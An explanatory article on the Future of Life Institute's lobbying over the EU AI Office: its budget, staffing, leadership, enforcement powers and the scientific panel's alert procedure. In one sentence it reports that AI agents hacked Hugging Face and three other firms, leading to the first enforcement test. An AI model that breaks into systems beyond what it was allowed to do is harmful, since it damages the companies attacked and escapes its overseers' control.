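# The Future of Life Institute's advocacy on the EU AI Office and its enforcement capacity

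## The AI Office and the Future of Life Institute's work in Brussels

The European AI Office is the department of the European Commission that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Its authority comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has pressed the EU since 2024 to give the Office more money, better-paid experts, technically competent leaders, independent advisers and powers that work in practice.

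### A department inside the Commission

The European Commission set up the Office before the AI Act was law. Parliament and the member states had reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the Commission wanted preparations to start before formal adoption. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024 and placed the Office inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology, and under that directorate-general's annual management plan. The Office is therefore part of the Commission, unlike the European Medicines Agency, which is a separate agency with its own legal personality and governing board.

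Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* described a leaked draft and reported that officials were still discussing whether the Office would have its own political objectives or work as an extension of the unit already responsible for the AI Act. The AI Act is closer to the second option. Its definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office investigates and helps prepare decisions, which the Commission then makes.

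DG CONNECT built the Office out of a directorate it already had. According to the law firm CMS, the former Directorate A became the AI Office on 16 June 2024, with five units and with its existing director, Lucilla Sioli, in charge. The Commission now lists six units in the European Commission's *European AI Office*:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
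- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

A lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs work alongside them.

Only two of the six names point to regulation or safety, which matches the Office's mixed mandate. As a supervisor, it develops tests and benchmarks for GPAI models, watches for unforeseen risks, investigates possible infringements, drafts guidelines and organises codes of practice. Under the same founding decision, it must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and help the EU's competitiveness. The total headcount of more than 125 people is therefore a poor measure of how many staff check models.

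### Whom the Office supervises

The Act calls the companies it covers "providers". A provider develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of GPAI models. A provider can be based anywhere, and offering a model to Europeans through a download, a cloud service or an app is enough to place it on the EU market.

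The European Commission first looks at how much computation was used to train a model. Under its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and so carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The provider may contest this classification, and the Commission may also designate a model below that threshold. A company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation, and almost no adaptations use that much.

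Most of the large developers have signed the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. PPC Land reported that Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act and has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

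National authorities, by contrast, deal mainly with AI systems, the finished products, whose uses the AI Act sorts by risk. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name at least one notifying authority, which designates the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale, and one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can fine their makers. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission had listed eight of a possible 27 national contact points.

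The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and changed how the AI Office and national authorities divide supervision. The Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, or by another company in the same corporate group. It also supervises AI systems inside the very large platforms and search engines covered by the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise some exceptions, including systems used in critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. The Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, while a German authority supervises a recruitment tool that a small German firm builds on an OpenAI model. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI systems used by EU institutions.

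The AI Office is the only enforcer for GPAI models. If a national data protection authority is short of staff, its counterparts elsewhere in the EU can at least press it through the cooperation procedures of EU data protection law. The AI Office has no such counterparts, which largely explains why FLI spends so much effort on one department.

### The duties came a year before the powers

The AI Act's duties on GPAI providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the GPAI dates, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted.

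A company that released a new model in October 2025 had to write technical documentation, give information to downstream providers (companies that build products on its model), adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model carried systemic risk, the company also had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it would cross the computation threshold, test the model, reduce the risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties were legally binding, but the Commission could not yet fine a company that ignored them or compel it to hand over the model for testing.

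In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission wrote that it expected providers to "informally collaborate" with the AI Office's technical staff during the year. For the first year only, if companies that had signed the Code of Practice did not carry out every commitment immediately, the Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not count the shortfall as a breach.

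A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, so the same company can have one model under full enforcement and another still in its grace period. The grace period probably matters less each month, because the leading developers replace their models quickly and each new model must follow the rules from its release.

The start of enforcement brought less immediate change than might be expected. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. Such a case soon followed, over AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms.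 Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared in mid-October, and on 6 December Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month.

### FLI's people and channels

FLI describes itself as an independent nonprofit that works to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". It makes research grants, runs public campaigns and lobbies governments. Its European work began in 2021, when it hired Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, an Estonian policy researcher who had researched trustworthy AI for the Commission. In January 2022 Brakel and Uuk answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose readers include many people worried about AI. They said FLI's two European priorities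 were mitigating the "(existential) risk" of increasingly powerful AI and regulating autonomous weapons. FLI's *About us* page, written for visitors looking up the AI Act, describes the same first priority in much milder terms, as promoting "the beneficial development of artificial intelligence".

Brakel now directs FLI's policy work worldwide. Uuk is Head of European Policy and Research.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) first large aim was to bring general-purpose systems into the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, which suited a CV-screening tool but worked poorly for a model with no single use. FLI's *Policy and Research* still lists broadening the Act's scope to cover general-purpose systems among its key recommendations. The final Act has a chapter on them. According to FLI's *Risto Uuk*, Uuk "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose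 AI and systemic risk. This is FLI's own account of its influence, and it is hard to test because many others wanted the same thing and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened the case for it. Now that the Act is law, FLI gives its European focus as "strong EU AI Act implementation", alongside a treaty on autonomous weapons.

FLI seeks to influence the EU institutions through three channels, the most formal of which is responding in writing to Commission consultations. It has submitted a position paper on the AI Act, feedback on AI liability and, in April 2026, comments on the draft rules for model evaluations and enforcement proceedings. Another is commenting to the press. By early 2022, the Brussels team had received coverage in Politico, Wired, Der Spiegel and the Frankfurter Allgemeine, among others.

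FLI's information services reach the most people. It runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, which offers a searchable text of the law, a tool for companies to check whether the law covers them, and explanatory guides, several of them about the AI Office. According to Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk*, the site is one of the top search results for the AI Act. Uuk writes the EU AI Act Newsletter, which appears every two weeks and has over 50,000 subscribers.

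The site is unofficial, though its name and .eu address could suggest otherwise. FLI discloses its role in the footer. The legal texts are the official ones from the EU's Official Journal, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives an FLI address for reporting mistakes. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is a safer source when exact wording matters, and the Commission runs an AI Act Service Desk for questions of interpretation.

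The explanations show little sign of slant, but the choice of subjects follows FLI's interests. FLI's *Robust governance for the AI Act* (2024), a digest of academic work, states that it offers no new perspectives, but it concentrates on the AI Office and GPAI. FLI also wants the Office to have more experts, and it uses the site to look for them among its readers. The site has a guide on why to work at the Office, and FLI's *The AI Office is hiring* advertised Commission posts for technology specialists.

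### Why FLI cares about staffing

FLI's case for a stronger Office starts from the premise that a rule binds a company only if somebody can check whether the company obeys it. Much of what the AI Act demands of GPAI providers, such as testing models, identifying their risks and protecting them from theft, happens out of public view, and the documents describing this work come from the providers themselves.

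Companies may also comply for other reasons, such as reputation and the demands of business customers. The year without enforcement powers offers some support for this, since the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers signed the Code and were implementing it. But those companies knew that fines were a year away, and the Commission knows about the implementation only through its dialogues with them, which are a form of checking. If the premise means that compliance will weaken without checks, it seems right, but the claim that there would be no compliance at all seems too strong.

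FLI's next premise is that checking the most advanced models takes technical skill that few people have. A lawyer can check whether a provider has published a training summary or adopted a copyright policy. But the duties for systemic-risk models require evaluation with "state-of-the-art" tools and "adequate" cybersecurity, and nobody can apply those words to a model without knowing the state of the art. The Office can get some of this knowledge from its scientific panel or from outside evaluators, but it would still need its own staff to decide what to ask them and to judge the answers when a provider disputes the results.

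FLI concludes from these premises that the law's effectiveness depends on staffing and procedure. The Office needs the right staff to recognise a problem, and procedures that give it access to a model in time to act. The argument holds up well for the systemic-risk duties, but it leaves out political will. However well staffed, the Office is part of the Commission, which also wants to speed up the use of AI and could prefer not to act even when it has all the evidence it needs.

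EU legislators have accepted, at least on paper, that the AI Office needs enough resources to enforce the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus added a paragraph to the Act under which the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" for enforcement. This provision is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure" and specifies no amount.

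## Budget, staff and leadership

### FLI's 2024 manifesto

FLI set out what it wanted for the AI Office on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament voted for the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Commission Manifesto* (2024) makes seven recommendations to the Commission that would take office after that year's elections. The first and the last concern the Office, and between them they contain six requests:

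- salaries high enough to attract technical experts whom industry usually hires
- leaders with "a deep understanding of AI technologies and the risks they pose"
- secondments (temporary loans of staff) from industry and civil society
- guaranteed funding until the next multiannual financial framework (MFF), the EU's seven-year budget, begins in 2028
- a dedicated budget line in that MFF, which runs to 2034
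- extra money for the computing power needed to evaluate powerful models

FLI modeled its staffing requests on the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The institute had already borrowed staff from outside government, and FLI wanted the AI Office to match its range of roles and pay.

Secondments are the most awkward of the six. They would bring in scarce skills cheaply, but an engineer on loan from Google would be supervising the company they came from and would return to. The manifesto does not discuss this conflict, although it warns in another recommendation that industry could co-opt the codes of practice.

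The funding requests arose because the EU had fixed its 2021-2027 budget before anyone planned an AI Office. Euronews (2024) reported in February that the Commission had told member states it was not counting on additional money. Countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would redistribute existing funds. The Commission planned to take money from the Digital Europe Programme, which FLI noted was originally meant for cybersecurity and supercomputing. With a dedicated budget line, the Office would not have to compete with those purposes for money, though Parliament and the member states would still decide each year how much to put in it.

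### How much money the Office has

The manifesto cites reports that the Office would have a budget of €12.76 million once it was fully developed in 2025. FLI thought this far too little and compared it with the 2024 budgets of two other EU bodies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had €24.33 million and 89 staff. The European Medicines Agency had €478.5 million and 897 staff.

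The Supervisor's budget comes to about €273,000 per employee. At that rate, the Office's €12.76 million would pay for about 47 people, less than half of the roughly 100 the Commission said it needed. This comparison probably understates how many people the Office could fund, because the Supervisor is a separate institution with its own management and administration, while the Office shares those of DG CONNECT. Divided among 100 people, the budget comes to about €128,000 each, which might cover their pay but would leave little for computing.

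The comparison with the Medicines Agency is weaker because only €34.8 million of the agency's budget, about 7%, came from the EU. Most of the rest came from fees that drug companies pay to have their products assessed. The €34.8 million is the fairer benchmark, and at the Supervisor's cost per head it would pay for about 127 people. The EU could also charge AI companies, an option FLI did not raise. The Commission already collects an annual supervisory fee from very large platforms under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act put no such fee on GPAI providers, and the manifesto does not propose one.

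In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave a much larger figure for the Office's budget, €46.5 million, citing the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the £100 million the UK institute started with. The article gives no period for the €46.5 million. Most likely, €12.76 million is an annual budget and €46.5 million is a total for several years. At €12.76 million a year, €46.5 million would last a little over three and a half years, which is close to the time between the Office's creation in early 2024 and the end of the current MFF in 2027.

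FLI's two main funding requests remain unresolved. The Digital Omnibus promised the Office "adequate resources" without specifying an amount, and the next MFF was still under negotiation in summer 2026. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice from July, the European Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel hiring depending on the 2027 budget and the new MFF.

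### How many people work there

In February 2024, the Commission first estimated that the Office would have about 100 staff, with 20 transferred internally and 80 recruited from elsewhere. By May, the plan was for 140, according to Eunews (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number.

The AI Office had around 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only around 30 worked specifically on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act. Voss called the Office "massively understaffed". It had 100 people by May 2025 (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*) and more than 125 by that autumn, according to Transformer.

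The AI Office has more than 140 staff, according to the Commission's latest total, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these numbers in a reply to an MEP, which Pisonero Hernández reported in June 2026 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

About half of these people enforce the AI Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit together employed 71 people at the end of July 2026. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36, slightly below Virkkunen's figure. Either way, the number of people working on enforcement has roughly doubled since Voss's count, growing faster than the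 Office as a whole.

The Commission's recruitment notice describes about 40 contract posts in the AI Office's two enforcement units during 2027, with applications open until 8 September 2026. McNeil (2026) wrote at the end of July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 more people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the same posts. If so, none of the new staff had started work when enforcement began on 2 August, though the coverage could give the impression that they had.

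### Why hiring has been slow

In the Transformer article, FLI's Risto Uuk said, "It is concerning that hiring is taking so long." He added that applications took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Transformer disclosed that FLI donates to its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The article also quotes several people with no stated link to FLI who agreed that the Office was struggling to hire.

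Uuk compared the Office with the UK AI Security Institute, which had about 250 staff in August 2025. He found it "hard to understand" why the Office was much less ambitious. Others in the article offered some reasons.

The Office's recent vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, said rigid pay scales left the Commission little room to offer more, whereas the UK institute could pay above normal civil service rates. The 2026 posts follow the EU's ordinary terms for contract staff, with a one-year contract that can be renewed up to a maximum of six years.

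Commission staff must also normally be EU citizens, while the UK institute can hire almost any nationality for many technical roles. The citizenship rule has exceptions, but using them is politically difficult. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after President Macron and others objected. Transformer also reported pressure to balance staff among the 27 nationalities. Baneth thought this was an implicit political wish, and the Commission's vacancies support his view. The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), an advertisement for a legal officer, encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries but reserves no posts for them.

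The Office would find few candidates even with more freedom to hire. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, said the pool of European AI talent was very small and that people in demand often moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. At least two of the Office's staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

The UK institute also has no law to enforce. For Uuk this made the contrast worse, since the Office has legal deadlines to meet. But it also makes the two bodies harder to compare. The institute can choose its research projects and work with companies that agree to cooperate. The Office needs lawyers and case handlers as well as scientists, because companies can challenge its findings in court.

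The figure of 250 also overstates the difference in technical strength. About 90 of the UK institute's staff were technical, while the AI Safety unit now has over 40 people, most of them technical, so the UK leads by between two and four to one. The unit has also attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute. Uuk's criticism of the Commission for taking months to process applicants still holds, because pay and citizenship rules explain only why good candidates are hard to find.

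### How many would be enough

The manifesto sets no target for staff numbers. Voss did: he wanted more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025, the same size that Virkkunen had promised for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI models alone by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

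Voss's target is higher but covers more work, because the Regulation and Compliance unit also deals with prohibited uses of AI and other parts of the Act. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, little more than half of Voss's target and two years after his deadline. Pour Demain's target is still possible, but the number of people supervising GPAI models would have to grow severalfold in four years.

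Both targets borrow from comparisons or projections, and neither can show how many people a good investigation of a frontier model takes, since the Office has yet to complete one. The Office also buys some of its expertise. In spring 2025 it prepared a €9.08 million tender for outside contractors, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described to its readers. Five of the six contracts each cover a type of risk:

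- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks

Under each of the first five contracts, the contractor runs workshops on how harm could occur, builds tests for models, writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk and then continues to monitor it. The sixth contract is for software and infrastructure to run models through many tests, including as agents that carry out tasks on their own. This is the closest the Office has publicly come to meeting FLI's request for separate computing funds.

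The tender is worth about 70% of the €12.76 million annual budget that FLI had criticised. Contractors can set their own experts' pay, so the arrangement avoids the EU's pay scales. But much of the knowledge stays with the contractor when the contract ends, and the Office still needs people who can judge the quality of a test.

### Three leadership posts

FLI wanted leaders who understood AI and its risks partly because they would have to explain the Office's mission and win support for it. The posts that matter most here are the head of the Office, the head of the AI Safety unit and the lead scientific adviser.

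The top post was still open in May 2024, when Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) called the vacancy a problem. Lucilla Sioli was appointed the following month. According to the encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, she has two doctorates in economics and has worked at the Commission since 1997. She knew EU AI policy and how to get things done in Brussels, which a new regulator needs, but this is not the technical understanding that FLI asked for.

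The AI Safety unit had no head for well over a year. About a hundred days after the Office opened, Petropoulos and Reddel pointed out in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the UK and US institutes had quickly hired people from leading AI companies, while the EU had not yet appointed a head of the unit or a scientific adviser. The unit still had no head in autumn 2025. By then the Code of Practice was finished and the duties on providers had begun, so the Office had done its most important preparatory work without the leader FLI had in mind. MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* later reported that the Commission had filled the post. Filling it was only part of what FLI wanted, because FLI also sought a head with expertise.

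The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer. The adviser guides the Office's scientific work on GPAI models, especially how it tests them. On FLI's AI Act website, Jones called the vacancy "a very important job opening" and gave a deadline of 13 December 2024. Dozens of people applied, but the post was still empty in May 2025, when the Commission said it would prefer a European, and it was empty that autumn too.

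On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as an adviser. Its press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes Abate as an expert on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, with a doctorate from Berkeley and earlier research posts at Stanford and SRI International. Petropoulos and Reddel had feared that the Commission would pick one of its own officials, but it did not. Abate has the clearest scientific expertise of the three and most clearly meets FLI's criterion, but as an adviser he does not run a unit or decide whether to open a case.

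FLI does not appear to have published a view of any of the three appointees.

### Political control and a growing workload

The Office is part of the Commission, so politicians make the final decisions in its cases. If its staff conclude that an American company should pay a large fine, the decision falls to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington and faces pressure over such fines. In 2025, FLI's newsletter reported on a US executive order threatening tariffs against countries that fine American technology companies.

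*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times investigation which found that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical downsides of acting alone. The same issue covered a new complaint from Voss, a member of von der Leyen's party, that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

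In its manifesto, FLI asks for secure funding for the AI Office but does not ask for a separate agency. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because FLI says the Office needs resources comparable to "other EU agencies" and uses two independent bodies as benchmarks. But every specific request assumes an Office within the Commission. A dedicated budget line would protect the Office's money from being diverted to other programmes, but it would not prevent commissioners from deciding not to act against a company.

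A separate agency would have more distance from trade policy, but creating one would require new legislation and probably take years. EU case law also limits how much discretion legislators can give an agency, so the Commission might have kept the final decision on fines anyway. An office inside the Commission benefits from its long experience of competition cases against large companies, and Christoph notes that central enforcement avoids the uneven results seen in data protection, which is left to 27 national systems.

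Petropoulos and Reddel raised the alternative of splitting the Office by task. They questioned whether one organisation should promote AI, keep it safe and regulate it, when these aims often conflict. They suggested that the Office might concentrate on regulation while a new European research body took over promoting AI. This would remove a conflict of interest among the staff, but commissioners would still control the regulator.

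The EU has instead given the Office more to do, since the Digital Omnibus extended its supervision from models to many finished AI products. In November 2025, shortly before the Commission proposed the change, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* a plan to hire 53 people for the extra enforcement and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Only about 40 posts are planned for 2027, and they have to cover all of the two units' enforcement work.

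FLI does not appear to have taken a public position on the Omnibus's changes to the Office. The changes could help FLI's cause, since one supervisor can now follow a risk from a model into the product built on it, but they could also draw staff away from the most advanced models, FLI's main concern. The Office already has to read submissions from three new reporting channels, for public complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. The rules on high-risk systems, which will add many more products to check, start to apply in December 2027. The new recruits should be in place by then if the budget allows.

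## The scientific panel of independent experts

The AI Office can also get technical knowledge from outside its staff. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Office and can send it formal warnings about GPAI models, called qualified alerts. On 18 October 2024, the European Commission published draft rules for the panel in its *Draft implementing regulation* (2024) and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. FLI replied on the last day. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the final rules, which are binding and set detailed procedure under the AI Act.

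### What the panel does

*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), on FLI's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the panel's tasks. Besides issuing alerts, the panel advises the Office on which models carry systemic risk and helps it develop benchmarks and other ways to test them. National market surveillance authorities can also ask for the panel's help if the Office agrees that they need it. The Commission may also appoint individual members to test models on its behalf.

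The panel relies heavily on the Commission, whose AI Office it advises. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat. For most tasks, the Commission consults the panel's chair and then chooses a rapporteur (the member who leads the work) and two contributors. It pays them only for tasks the Office requested.

Members can start an alert without waiting for the Office to ask, which makes this their most independent power. They do the work unpaid.

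### How a qualified alert works

The European Commission's *Article 90* gives two possible grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert then goes through these steps:

1. One or more members decide to prepare it. They set out the facts and their reasons, and name a contact point at the provider.
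2. The panel votes. A simple majority of all members must agree, which means 31 votes on a full panel of 60.
3. The panel sends the alert to the Office through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
4. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers, for example by demanding information or testing the model. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
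5. Before acting, the Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures.

The Office can get more than two weeks by asking for more information at any time before it decides, because the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask. It also does not require the Office to explain why it closed an alert, or to tell the Board that it did.

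### Getting information from a provider

The panel cannot demand documents directly from a company. A rapporteur can ask the Office to obtain them if at least a third of the members (20 on a full panel) support the request. The request must show that the rapporteur needs the information to do the task and is asking for no more than the task requires.

The Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it can prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the demand to the provider. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. The Office reports regularly to the Board on all these requests.

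This route has two weaknesses for a member who wants to prepare an alert. Only an appointed rapporteur can use it, and the panel does not make the appointment. Also, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the documents the provider hands over. If an alert relied on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes would have to come from members who had not read them.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, wanted the Commission to remove the references to trade secrets. In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), it argued that members' duty of professional secrecy was enough protection. The Commission kept the references.

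### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024) proposes new wording for eight articles of the draft regulation. Other consultation replies also quote or describe the draft, including those from ICCL, the actuaries' association AAE (2024) and the computing society ACM, in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024).

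| Subject | October 2024 draft | FLI's request | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for an alert | Qualified majority | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| Nationality | No more than three experts per member state | One to three from each EU and EEA country; at least four-fifths of the panel from these countries | The same, but the one-to-three rule gives way if the panel would lack expertise |
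| Fields of expertise | Multidisciplinary scientific or technical expertise, including applied sectors and fundamental rights | A list of fields, including model testing, safety engineering and cybersecurity, with enough technical depth to evaluate advanced models | Broad wording that adds "sociotechnical" expertise; no list of technical fields |
| Replacing members | From a reserve list | Through a new open call | From the reserve list, or through a new call "where necessary" |
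| Outside groups | Hearings, with no explicit duty to consult | A duty to consult civil society, academia and industry; minutes of hearings online within two weeks | Optional hearings; participants and conclusions online |
| Declarations of interest | Due with each application | Online within two weeks | Online "without undue delay" |
| Publication of alerts | Public access to the panel's work | Alerts online, without details that identify the model or provider | Alerts not among the documents to be published |
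| Office's decision on an alert | No publication | A public summary | No publication |

The simple majority is FLI's clearest success, but this does not prove that FLI caused the change. Other respondents could have wanted it too, as could the member states, whose representatives gave an opinion on the final text. The Commission also made changes that FLI had not requested, such as adding a deadline for the Office to process the panel's requests, which ICCL had asked for.

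Some of the other matches are even weaker evidence of FLI's influence. The limit of three experts per member state was already in the draft, since ACM objected to it. The Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68*, already required experts' declarations of interest to be public. FLI proposed adding only a two-week deadline, which the Commission did not adopt.

FLI had more success on expertise than the table suggests. The Commission left FLI's list out of the regulation, but the later call for applicants specified technical fields, including model evaluation and risk assessment. The call may be the better place for such a list, because the Commission can update it for each two-year term without amending the regulation.

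### The voting threshold

FLI's main argument for a simple majority was that an alert does not by itself classify a model as a systemic risk. The Commission still has to decide that. FLI therefore called a qualified majority "an unnecessarily high bar". It warned that deadlock or long deliberations could keep important evidence from the Office while models were advancing quickly.

The case for a higher threshold is that an alert can have serious consequences for the provider. It can lead to demands for documents, tests of the model or a designation that brings extra duties, and if it leaked, it could worry customers and investors. The Commission gave the "possible implications" for providers as its reason for requiring at least a simple majority. An alert with broader support would also be harder for the Office to dismiss. If the qualified majority had been two-thirds, an alert would have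 needed 40 votes.

FLI has the better argument, because the Office reviews every alert before the provider faces any consequences. A mistaken alert takes up some of the Office's time, but a missed one could leave a dangerous model on the market.

Even 31 votes could be hard to get. Members who do not vote in effect count against the alert, unless the panel's rules allow a "silence procedure", which treats a lack of objection as consent. The members also have different specialisms, and probably only a few know much about biological weapons, so an alert on that subject would need votes from many who do not. A group of 20 worried specialists could support a request for information but could not issue an alert.

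### Secrecy

FLI wanted the public to see the alerts, with identifying details removed, and a summary of what the Office decided to do about each one. It argued that outside researchers could then check the panel's assessments and build on them. If the Commission planned to designate a model as a systemic risk, the summaries would also warn companies whose products depend on it.

Removing names might not protect a provider very well. So few companies develop the most advanced models that a description of the risk could reveal which model the panel meant, and the company would come under suspicion before the Office had tested anything. Publishing the alert only after the Office had decided would reduce this problem but give other companies less warning.

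The adopted rules make the panel's opinions and recommendations public, unless doing so would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The rules do not list alerts, or the Office's decisions on them, among the documents to be made public.

The lack of a public summary is probably FLI's most important defeat over the panel. A summary would have made it harder for the Commission to quietly decline to act for political reasons. Without one, the public might never learn that the Office had closed an alert that 31 experts supported.

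### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission invited applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, announcing the appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The appointments came ten months after the duties on GPAI providers began and two months before the Office could enforce them. The experts serve renewable two-year terms.

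The nationality rules cover 30 countries: the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). Giving each country one seat leaves 30 of the panel's 60 seats. FLI put the remainder at 29, apparently because it also counted Switzerland, which is outside the EEA. At least 48 members must be EU or EEA nationals, so at most 12 can come from elsewhere. FLI supported including some members from elsewhere because expertise on AI risks is scarce everywhere and Europeans would keep their majority.

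The European Commission appointed nearly as many experts from outside the EU and EEA as the rules allow. Its list of members has 49 EU or EEA nationals and 11 others, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Every EU country has at least one expert, but EEA member Liechtenstein has none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. ACM had worried that this limit could exclude rare expertise concentrated in a few places.

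Most of the panel's 60 members work in academia, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society. Their fields include testing what models can do, offensive cyber risks, providers' own security and the measurement of computing power. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge, two other members work there and two more used to.

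### How independent the members are

The draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in an AI provider, as ICCL quoted it. The final rule is narrower, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) also noted. During their term, members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests that could reasonably seem to compromise them, but the rule does not expressly exclude people who own shares in a provider or used to work for one.

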